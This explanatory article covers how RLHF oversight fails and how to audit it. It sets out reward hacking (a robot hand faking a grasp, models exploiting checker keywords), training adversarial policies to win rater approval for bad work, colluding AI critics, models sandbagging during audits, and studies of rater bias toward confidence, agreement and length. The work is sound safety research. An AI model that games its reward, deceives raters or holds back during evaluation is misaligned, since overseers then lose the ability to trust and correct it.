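# Training adversarial policies against human raters to audit oversight

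## How human ratings train AI systems, and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for behaviour that people recognize when they see it but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. Raters, the people who supply the judgements, are often contractors working quickly, and they make mistakes. If they consistently overrate a certain kind of output, the system can raise its score by producing more of it. One proposed safeguard is to look for such mistakes by training a model to win raters' approval for bad outputs and counting how often it succeeds.

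### From ratings to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule by which a model turns inputs into outputs or actions, so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Such a policy needs feedback on hundreds or thousands of hours of behaviour, which is too much to pay a person to watch. So the researchers trained a second network to predict the person's judgments, and trained the policy on those predictions.

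The training runs as a loop. The policy acts, and the software cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the result. A contractor who has read a short description of the task picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. The second network, which researchers now call a reward model, then adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far. It assumes that a person's chance of preferring clip A to clip B depends on the clips' scores, r, in this way:

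P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If one clip scores one point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Training the policy to maximize the predicted scores changes its behavior, which provides new clips for raters to compare.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, describes a robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements. The judgements took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, so the reward model had to estimate the reward for everything the person did not look at.

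Language models go through the same steps, except that raters compare two whole replies to a prompt instead of two clips from a game. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The oversight pipeline is everything that turns an output into a reward: the raters, their instructions and time limits, any tools or AI help they have, and the reward model.

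### Three rewards, two gaps

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards that are easy to confuse. R* is true quality. Establishing it requires a ground truth, meaning a more reliable judgement than is practical to collect during training, such as one from experts without a time limit. R-human is an individual rater's judgement, usually made in a hurry. R-train is the number that training maximizes, usually the reward model's score. In their experiments, raters made mistakes more often when judging a model's outputs after ordinary RLHF.

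For example, a model might choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. R* comes from an answer key that several people settled with no time limit. R-human comes from a person who has three minutes to read the model's answer and argument and decide whether to believe them. R-train comes from a network trained on many such decisions to predict the next one.

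The policy is trained only on R-train. Where R-train differs from R*, the policy can gain reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The 2017 work contains two examples that went wrong in different places.

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all their ratings at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, so R-train diverged from R-human. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to the same volley repeating endlessly. Anyone watching could see the problem, and gathering ratings throughout training prevented it.

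The other example is a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's post, the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. This fooled the evaluators themselves, so a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded it too. More ratings from the same camera would not have helped, because R-human itself differed from R*. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

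Someone had to notice the trick before anyone could fix it. Noticing a trick is feasible when raters are watching one hand and one object, but much less feasible with the long technical answers they now judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics at OpenAI that found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

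### Random error and systematic error

A training pipeline can tolerate many rating mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them in their reward model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison, and so picks the worse clip at least 5% of the time. Random errors like these make the difference between good and bad outputs less clear, but the good ones still rank higher.

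Two raters might each accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The first errs at random, so any wrong answer has a 10% chance of being accepted, however it is worded. The second accepts every wrong answer written in one style, such as with a confident string of page references, and rejects the rest. That style makes up 10% of the wrong answers.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Two raters each accept all 600 right answers and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, but one errs at random and the other has a weakness for page references. An auditor would find the same false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted as right) for both raters, 10%. If the policy is trained against the random rater, it can raise its expected score only by getting more answers right, because no wording makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If it is trained against the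 other rater, it can add page references to all 400 wrong answers and have all 1,000 answers accepted. That raises the false positive rate to 100%, while the share of answers that are right stays at 60%.

Collecting more ratings reduces only random error. If three people err independently at a rate of 10%, a majority of them will accept a wrong answer less than 3% of the time. But if all three are swayed by page references in the same way, they will accept the same wrong answers as any one of them would. People plausibly do share such weaknesses. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. A systematic error is exploitable if a policy can learn to trigger it for reward.

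The best controlled evidence on the difference comes from automatic checkers, where researchers can plant an error and measure its effect on training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, rewarding them whenever the checker accepted an answer. Moderate amounts of random error slowed training but hardly changed the final performance. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that 85.6% of answers were right with a checker without planted errors, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

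The two words did such different damage because of the behavior that accompanied them. A model that opened every answer with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Answers containing "python" often wrote out code and then made up its output, so rewarding the word also rewarded that habit. In a larger run with many short phrases, Egashira and colleagues found that two measurements taken before training largely accounted for the outcome. One was how often a phrase already appeared in the model's answers. The other, called conditional advantage, was whether answers containing the phrase were better or worse than the model's other attempts at the same question. Phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse if they were frequent and tended to fade out if they were rare.

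The checker's starting error rate poorly predicted how well the trained model would turn out. One version accepted any number within a margin on either side of the right answer. When the researchers changed it to accept near misses on one side only, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained model came out worse. This is a problem for vetting raters with a spot check of current outputs, which measures that same starting rate.

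Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that when models grade their own work, wrong acceptances are also much more damaging than wrong rejections at the same overall level of noise.

None of these checkers was a person, and human weaknesses are probably vaguer than a keyword. A model may not learn to exploit a weakness that earns reward only some of the time. Gupta and Joshi note that a trigger that fired in half of cases went unexploited. Random error can also do harm. In one study they review, a Qwen model trained almost normally with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, whereas a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Still, the main result logically applies to human raters too. How often they err on current outputs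 does not establish how often they will err on the outputs that training later produces.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

The phrase "adversarial policy" comes from work on game-playing agents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated robots that had learned to play by competing against copies of themselves, stopped their training, and trained new opponents rewarded only for beating them. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then played far worse.

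Blockers that flailed at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. The search had found particular positions that worked on this runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost more often to the normal blocker.

The adversary needed less than 3% of the training steps its victim had received, and it had access only to the victim's behaviour, not its internal workings. Retraining the victim against this adversary protected it from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new one that beat the retrained victim.

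The audit applies the same method, with a human rater in place of the runner and wrong answers in place of contorted bodies. The rater judges ordinary outputs well, so the adversarial policy searches for unusual ones that the rater will wrongly approve. One important difference is that Gleave and colleagues' adversaries trained for 20 million steps against a network that never changed, whereas people tire, charge by the hour, and may catch on.

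### How much training still rests on raters

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues wrote that developers trained the most capable deployed systems with RLHF. Two substitutes now replace some human ratings. Where a task has a checkable result, as in mathematics and much of programming, software compares the answer with a key or runs tests. Gupta and Joshi describe such checks as the basis of most open reasoning models. For other tasks, another language model can rate the answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) notes that AI preferences increasingly replace human ones because they are much cheaper and easier to collect.

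Accounts of how much rating people still do vary, partly by company. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes the largest shift away from human rating. DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, and had the language model itself grade hard-to-check answers against written rubrics, using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

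Anthropic still employs human raters. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, without giving amounts. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and that there is little transparency about the process. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, many systems retain some human supervision as an anchor because bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort the training objective.

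Human ratings probably decide a smaller part of frontier training than they did in 2024, though none of these sources gives a percentage. The ratings still used tend to be for tasks with no answer key, where a rater's mistakes are also hardest to spot. Giving those tasks to an AI judge doesn't solve the problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to approve them.

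Developers can train an adversarial policy to win raters' approval for bad outputs and measure how often it succeeds. This might reveal the errors that raters reliably make before ordinary training exploits them. Supporters argue that only a search under the same optimization pressure as training will find those errors. Others would measure raters' biases directly, in controlled comparisons without an adversary, and expect to learn much of the same at lower cost and risk. Still others doubt that any search will be complete, and would rather work on oversight that holds up even when raters have undiscovered weaknesses.

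## The case for training a policy to fool the overseer

A developer cannot list the errors that its raters miss, and checking current outputs more closely does not reliably show which errors a model will learn to exploit in later training. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed producing these failures on purpose. The developer takes the model it plans to use and trains a version of it to do bad work that the oversight pipeline approves, on tasks where the developer can tell by other means that the work is bad. If this training succeeds, the pipeline has a flaw that a model might also learn to exploit in ordinary training. If a serious attempt fails, the developer has a reason to trust the pipeline.

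Shlegeris and Greenblatt want to test oversight by attacking it, which they call meta-level adversarial evaluation. In ordinary red-teaming, testers look for inputs that make a model fail, such as an odd phrasing that causes a translation model to drop a sentence. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would instead search over models for one whose bad translations the raters pass.

### Adequate for which model, and where

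The adversarial policy is meant to test local adequacy. An oversight process is locally adequate for a given model and use if it can detect when the model's actions in that use would have harmful consequences, in cases where the model knows they would. The last condition excludes honest accidents, such as a recipe assistant recommending a flour that turns out a month later to be contaminated. The concern is a recipe that the model knows will not rise but that looks fine to the rater.

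"Local" is a real restriction, because raters with three minutes per item may be adequate for a small model that summarizes children's stories but not for a larger one that summarizes contracts. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would therefore run a separate evaluation for each use, since the likely failures and available fixes differ between, say, programming help and writing advice.

Much of the proposal's appeal is that a developer can run the evaluation on the very model it is about to deploy, so no one has to guess how a result from a weak model carries over to a strong one. Alignment researchers today mostly extrapolate from the models they have to stronger ones that nobody has built. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect that once dangerously powerful models exist, the people responsible for them will spend much of their time adjusting the oversight and measuring again.

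The adversarial policy targets the whole pipeline, including the human raters. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model, as with the Pong agent, but they don't help when the raters themselves are fooled, as with the robot hand. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think reward models are probably easy to fool, but that a developer can tolerate this as long as it keeps collecting ratings on the policy's latest behaviour and retraining the reward model. They disagree with researchers who treat the fragility of learned models as a central danger.

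### Paying a policy to be bad without looking bad

Where the auditors have both the pipeline's score and a more reliable one, the simplest way to train the adversarial policy is to combine them:

R = αR_oversight − (1 − α)R_true

R_oversight is the score from the pipeline under test. R_true is the score from the ground truth, which the raters never see. The minus sign makes the policy adversarial, because the policy gains reward when its work is approved and loses reward when its work is good. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each term.

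At α = 1 the second term vanishes and this is ordinary training. At lower α, the objective favors giving up a point of approval whenever doing so lowers true quality by more than α/(1 − α) points. That threshold is nine points at α = 0.9 and one point at α = 0.5. At α = 0 approval doesn't count, and the policy is trained only to do as badly as it can.

In the earlier example, a model answers questions about a long passage. One score is the share of its answers that the raters accept, and the other is the share that matches the auditors' answer key. The numbers here are invented.

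| α | Accepted by raters | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At α = 0.9 the ordinary policy would earn 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.645, while the adversarial one earns 0.9 × 0.79 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.671. The adversarial policy earns more at any α below about 0.97, so even a slight incentive to do badly is enough to produce it. Raters' false positive rate on its answers is at least 65%, since 60% of the answers are wrong and raters must have accepted at least 39 of those 60 percentage points. For the ordinary policy, the same calculation gives a minimum of 20%.

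Each value of α gives one point on a trade-off curve, with approval on the horizontal axis and true quality on the vertical axis. If the raters are hard to fool, the curve slopes steadily because a policy can't get worse without losing approval. The curve has a nearly vertical section if they are easy to fool, since quality falls sharply there while approval hardly changes.

The bottom row of the table has the worst answers, but it is little evidence against the raters, who rejected 90% of them. A developer watching the ratings would immediately notice a problem there, but not in the row where approval is 0.79. This is why Shlegeris and Greenblatt judge a pipeline by the worst policy whose approval still looks normal. One way they suggest to define "normal" is to require the adversarial policy to beat the tenth percentile of scores from ordinary training. Suppose nine out of ten ordinary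 runs here score above 0.78. Then the policy at 0.79 passes, the policy at 0.60 does not, and the pipeline's result is 0.40, compared with the 0.75 the developer thought it was getting.

They also require that no single action score much worse than any seen in ordinary training. Otherwise, a good average score could hide one answer so absurd that any rater would have flagged it.

The same measure can compare two pipelines. If a search tool for the raters raised the worst passing policy from 0.40 to 0.70, the tool would be well worth paying for. The developer might never learn this from ordinary training, which could easily produce a policy at 0.75 with or without the tool. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) ranks oversight methods by a related quantity: how far each method favours an AI that tells the truth over one that deceives.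 The paper tries this benchmark on debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides.

Successful attacks are also useful as examples. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* makes a similar argument about human judges and compares the work to finding and patching flaws in software. In its proposal, one model learns to trick a person into rewarding bad work, another analyses how the trick worked, and a third learns to warn people when the same technique reappears. Repeating this with each new generation of models would let defenders see a technique before a deployed model used it. According to the essay, the worst forms of manipulation may be too complicated or context-dependent to catch this way. A reader also objected that a list of tricks that work on people would be just as useful to a fraudster.

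### A trial in a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a direct test of the idea in a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A small language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guessed.

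The overseers were also programs, each built to predict that score from the clue, and the researchers gave most of them a specific flaw. One ignored two of the four bad words. Another treated two of the bad words as half as similar to the clue as they were. The researchers trained the model against each overseer, both with and without an added incentive to get a low true score.

| Overseer | Incentive to deceive | True score | Overseer's score |
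|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | none or strong | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Ignores two bad words | none | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| Ignores two bad words | strong | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Underweights two bad words | none | 2.69 | 4.26 |
| Underweights two bad words | strong | 1.46 | 3.94 |

The incentive lowered the careless overseer's score by about 0.2 points and the true score by more than a full point. When the overseer ignored only one bad word, the tradeoff favored the adversary even more, with a more moderate incentive lowering the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's by about 0.05. Both flaws already inflated the overseer's scores without any incentive, so an auditor comparing the two scores after ordinary training would have known that something was wrong, but the adversary showed how much worse the problem could get.

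The researchers had written these flaws into the overseers, so the experiment shows that the search can find a weakness that is certain to exist and never changes. How far the true score fell also depended on the adversary, so an audit with a weak one would have made the overseer look better than it was. A simple best-of-n search, which generates many clues and keeps the one that scores highest, drove the true score under the careless overseer down to 1.12, well below the score reached with the trained language model.

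The reward also had to be changed, because an early version damaged training even when the overseer was flawless. The researchers replaced it with one that leaves the reward unchanged whenever the overseer and the reference agree. The α formula has the same problem as the early version. If the raters are always right, R_oversight equals R_true and the formula reduces to (2α − 1)R_true. At α = 0.75 the policy gets half the usual signal, and at α = 0.5 it gets none. A poor score in such a run might then reflect a policy that learned nothing rather than one that learned to deceive.

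A reader of the Codenames work suggested setting a floor on approval and minimizing the true score above it. This matches the verdict rule directly and finds policies that a weighted sum can miss. Suppose the invented table also included a policy with 0.70 approval and 0.33 true quality, and the developer considered any approval above 0.65 normal. That policy would be the worst one that passes, but no value of α would select it, because at each value one of its neighbours in the table earns more. A search with an approval floor of 0.65 would select it.

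### Knowing that the work is bad

All of this depends on the auditors being able to judge better than the raters, which nobody can do for the failures a developer fears most. Shlegeris and Greenblatt propose building proxy failures that are about as hard to sneak past the raters as the real ones, but that the auditors can recognize. They describe four ways to do this.

The simplest way to audit oversight is to check some answers more thoroughly than would be practical during training. For example, raters get three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and then people with no time limit read the whole passage and recheck a few hundred of the answers. An answer counts as a proxy failure if it looks fine to the raters but the second group finds it very bad. Developers already compare cheap labels with expensive ones, so this method requires little new work.

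Auditors can also alter the task so that the bad outcome becomes visible. Suppose a model writes spreadsheets for household budgets, raters review them by reading the formulas, and the auditors worry that a total could be wrong without anyone noticing. They train the model to write spreadsheets that raters approve but that show the number 7 as the total when opened. The auditors can then open an approved file to check whether the model succeeded. The comparison is fair only if the model could get the 7 past raters exactly when it could get a subtler error past them, so the altered task has to contain most of the difficulty of the real failure. Here it plausibly does, since in both cases the hard part is hiding a faulty formula from someone reading it. The method suits flagrant failures but is much less help for detecting answers that are slightly less useful than they could have been.

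A third approach is to give raters who are as uninformed as the real overseers a subject that other people understand better. Shlegeris and Greenblatt imagine a model that assists with research in a new branch of mathematics, where the only available overseers are still learning the field. The auditors run the test in number theory instead. They recruit mathematicians who know about as little number theory as the real overseers know of the new field, have them rate the model's advice, and use number theorists' judgments as the ground truth. The same approach works for forecasts. Raters judge a prediction about a past event using only documents from before it, and the auditors look up what happened. There should be plenty of subjects to choose from, because people have spent enormous effort on specialities that almost nobody else understands. Matching the raters to the real overseers is harder,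 and if the raters are weaker, the audit will exaggerate the problem.

The last method needs no answer key. The auditors train two copies of the model to win raters' approval while contradicting each other as flagrantly as possible. If raters approve one museum guide that dates a vase to 300 BC and another that dates it to the eighteenth century, at least one of the guides is badly wrong, and the auditors don't need to know which. But raters may still be unreliable when the two copies agree, because a false belief the raters share about vases might force every approved guide to repeat it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt would therefore use contradiction tests alongside tests that have a ground truth.

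The developer extrapolates from results on several such proxies to the use it cares about. It has to extrapolate less when the proxy is a small change to the real task, as with the spreadsheet, and more when the auditors had to find a proxy in another field. Shlegeris and Greenblatt claim that a failed search demonstrates local adequacy if the proxies are good and training brings out the worst the model can do. They think both conditions will often hold for the first models dangerous enough to matter. The second fails if a model deliberately holds back during the audit, which they regard as a serious problem but probably not a fatal one.

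### Why not simply check the trained model?

Sandwiching is an older and simpler test, in which weak overseers train or question a model and experts who took no part then check the result. The model is sandwiched between the two groups because it knows more than the overseers but is less reliable than the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which credits the idea to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, turns it into a research programme in which researchers try an oversight technique, have the experts score the outcome, improve the technique and repeat. In the paper's first experiment, non-experts got knowledge from a language model by talking to it, and this worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two hard sets of questions.

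Sandwiching is the case where α = 1 in the reward formula. The experts measure how good the model is, but nobody tries to make it behave badly, so in the invented example they would report 0.75 and never see the policy that scores 0.40.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt grant sandwiching one clear advantage. It evaluates the model that ordinary training produces, so it can detect improvements that make the model more capable or more inclined to behave well without changing the oversight. The adversarial version forces the model to behave badly whatever its inclinations, so it would miss these gains, and a developer who ran only that test would underrate its model. Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not know of any intervention of this kind that seemed very useful, but expected that some might appear.

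Their case for the adversary starts from the purpose of oversight, which may be to ensure more than good behaviour on average. Many plans for preventing a sudden disaster assume some check, perhaps slow and expensive, that can recognize any catastrophic action the model is able to take. A model that behaves well throughout a sandwiching experiment provides no evidence about that check, because there was nothing for the check to catch.

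Another reason to train a policy adversarially is that ratings do not settle which policy the developer gets if several would earn nearly the same approval, as in the example. A misaligned model might do badly only in subjects where it knows that experts cannot check its answers. The sandwiching result would then be an overestimate for those subjects, which are the ones that matter. An adversarial audit settles which policy the model learns by rewarding it for doing badly where the experts can see it. Because the reward determines the behavior, the auditors do not need to disguise the test. A spreadsheet task with a reward for showing the number 7 is obviously artificial, and the model may know that.

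Sandwiching does not work with some of the proxies. No model trained in the ordinary way would put a 7 in a household budget, so a sandwiching experiment on that task would find no failures, no matter how careless the raters were.

The Codenames researchers add a practical reason, which is that one good sandwiching result comes from one training run that happened to go well, and another model or other training settings might give a different result. If a model performs well even when rewarded for cheating, luck is a less likely explanation. I would not rely much on any single number from either method, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt themselves recommend running both.

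### Overseers that have AI help

The proposal is unfinished for raters who work with AI assistance, which is increasingly common. If one model writes an answer and another points out its mistakes to the rater, the two might collude, so the auditors have to attack the whole set of models together. Shlegeris and Greenblatt sketched a procedure based on equilibrium, a state in which no model could gain by changing its behaviour alone. The developers state how close to equilibrium their training reliably gets, and the auditors try to produce a set of models that is equally close but does bad work.

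They could not make this precise. It is unclear what equilibrium means when the models share some of their parameters. In practice, training one model while the others stay frozen also tends to uncover new ways of beating them, much as the adversarial blockers beat their runners, which means the original set was never in equilibrium. Every formal version they tried had a counterexample. They considered the counterexamples unrealistic, and thought people might use common sense to decide whether the attackers had found something real.

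The word game offers a little evidence. In one version, a second model trained alongside the first warned the overseer about bad words. The overseer that otherwise ignored bad words no longer had to find them itself, and the incentive to deceive now lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. The warnings did not help the overseer that misjudged similarity, which still accepted too much. A reader also pointed out that critics are unusually safe in this game because the best possible objection names the word that limits the true score. A critic therefore cannot win with an objection that is persuasive but wrong, as it could in arguments about contracts or medical advice.

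Shlegeris and Greenblatt also assume that auditors can think of the kinds of tricks a model might use, since auditors who couldn't would build the wrong proxies. They find this assumption plausible even for models somewhat smarter than people, because imagining a deception is much easier than carrying one out, though they expect the assumption to fail at some point.

Shlegeris later regretted that no one had developed the proposal's arguments much further, that there was still little empirical research on it, and that no one had carefully worked out how it relates to neighbouring ideas such as prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to convince another. Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) have since presented *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* as an evaluation of the kind Shlegeris and Greenblatt described. They found research proposals that a weaker AI scorer rated highly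 and a better-informed one rated poorly. Neither that study nor the word game used a human rater as the overseer.

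## The case for measuring rater bias without an adversary

Researchers have studied human raters' mistakes for years without training a model to cause them. Some change one property of an answer, such as how confident it sounds, and check whether the ratings change. Others analyse existing ratings to find which properties were associated with approval. Both methods produce an effect size, a measure of how much a property shifts people's judgement. An adversarial policy that wins approval for bad answers shows that raters have a weakness, but someone then has to read the answers to identify it.

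Bias studies also raise fewer objections, because nobody rewards a model for misleading people and, where the ratings already exist, no rater has to see anything new. They are also cheap. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers 30p to rate a pair of outputs and 60p to check a pair for errors, so the 7,200 annotations in their main experiment cost at most about £4,300 in payments to raters. A developer who knows the size of a bias can also try to subtract it from the ratings.

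### Confidence, agreement and length

That experiment tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

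| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative outputs had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet raters reported less than a third as many. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains some of the difference in true errors. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their error counts are only an estimate. But in the authoritative outputs, raters reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found, and that gap is too wide for slight bias in the checking to explain. Wu and Aji found a related weakness in *Style Over Substance* (2025), where judges of deliberately flawed answers rated those with factual errors above those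 that were too short or ungrammatical.

A rater may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model agreed with users too readily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had already collected. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature shifted the rater's choice, holding the others constant.

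No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness also helped. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of a fresh set of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. This result supports the method, since anyone can read a list of 23 features.

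Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with people is often correct, which makes the earlier finding on agreement look less simple. They had a language model place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judge separately whether the user's claim was valid. The model matched human labels about 92% of the time. They then subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable answer from how often raters preferred the more agreeable one.

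The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Raters often preferred agreement most when the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

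So a developer cannot look up how much raters like flattery and apply that number to its own raters. It has to measure their bias using its own instructions and prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even sound ratings can cause problems in training. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward agreement are judging well, but a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with everyone.

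In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that raters' slight preference for longer answers had a large effect on RLHF. In their human-rated set of questions and answers, raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. RLHF on those ratings raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When the researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

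Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Its answers beat the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons in place of people, and the researchers warn that these judges may share the bias toward length.

The researchers mostly blamed the reward model, which learned the easy feature and little else. A mild preference among raters gave little warning of how far training would amplify it, which is a problem for auditors. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a similar result for formatting, where less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a model a significant bias. Still, these studies found and measured the problem without an adversary.

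### Subtracting a known bias

Public rankings of chatbots show the correction at its simplest. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind Chatbot Arena, describes how the ranking changed after the group controlled for length and formatting. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β, that best explains the votes. The corrected one adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

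Fitting β and γ together estimates how the models would rank if they all wrote in the same style. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

According to Arena, as the site is now called, length was the dominant style factor and formatting mattered much less. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emotional tone and emojis to the correction, after which Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. The ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also controls for each answer's loading time.

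These corrections can remove too much. A longer answer might win because people are impressed by length or because it contains more of what they needed, and the regression subtracts both effects. It is hard to tell them apart without an outside measure of quality. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that a length correction to an AI judge's ranking raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Arena's voters were also biased toward longer answers.

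Correcting the training data is harder still. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on technical questions rated by upvotes, where the trained model wrote shorter answers and AI judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On the human-rated set, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On a third set, with labels generated by software, the reward model's scores followed length almost as closely as before. Changing the question raters are asked does not reliably help either. When Wu and Aji had judges score accuracy separately from other qualities, AI judges improved but crowd workers did not improve significantly.

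### Biases that nobody listed

The studies of confidence, agreement and length each tested a bias that researchers already suspected. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that doesn't require a prior suspicion. It turns a set of preferences into written principles that a person can inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

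The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that must rebuild its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference between answers. About four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and another model tests the description on 300 new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

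On average, the features captured about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict beyond chance. In one dataset where annotators explained their choices in writing, the explanations matched one of the active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

In the Chatbot Arena data, the largest effect was a 31-point penalty for refusing a request. In many of these pairs, one response properly refused a toxic request and the other gave an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no loss on the other tests. This is about the best result a bias study could produce, because the method revealed an unexpected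 fault, traced it to particular ratings and made it easy to repair.

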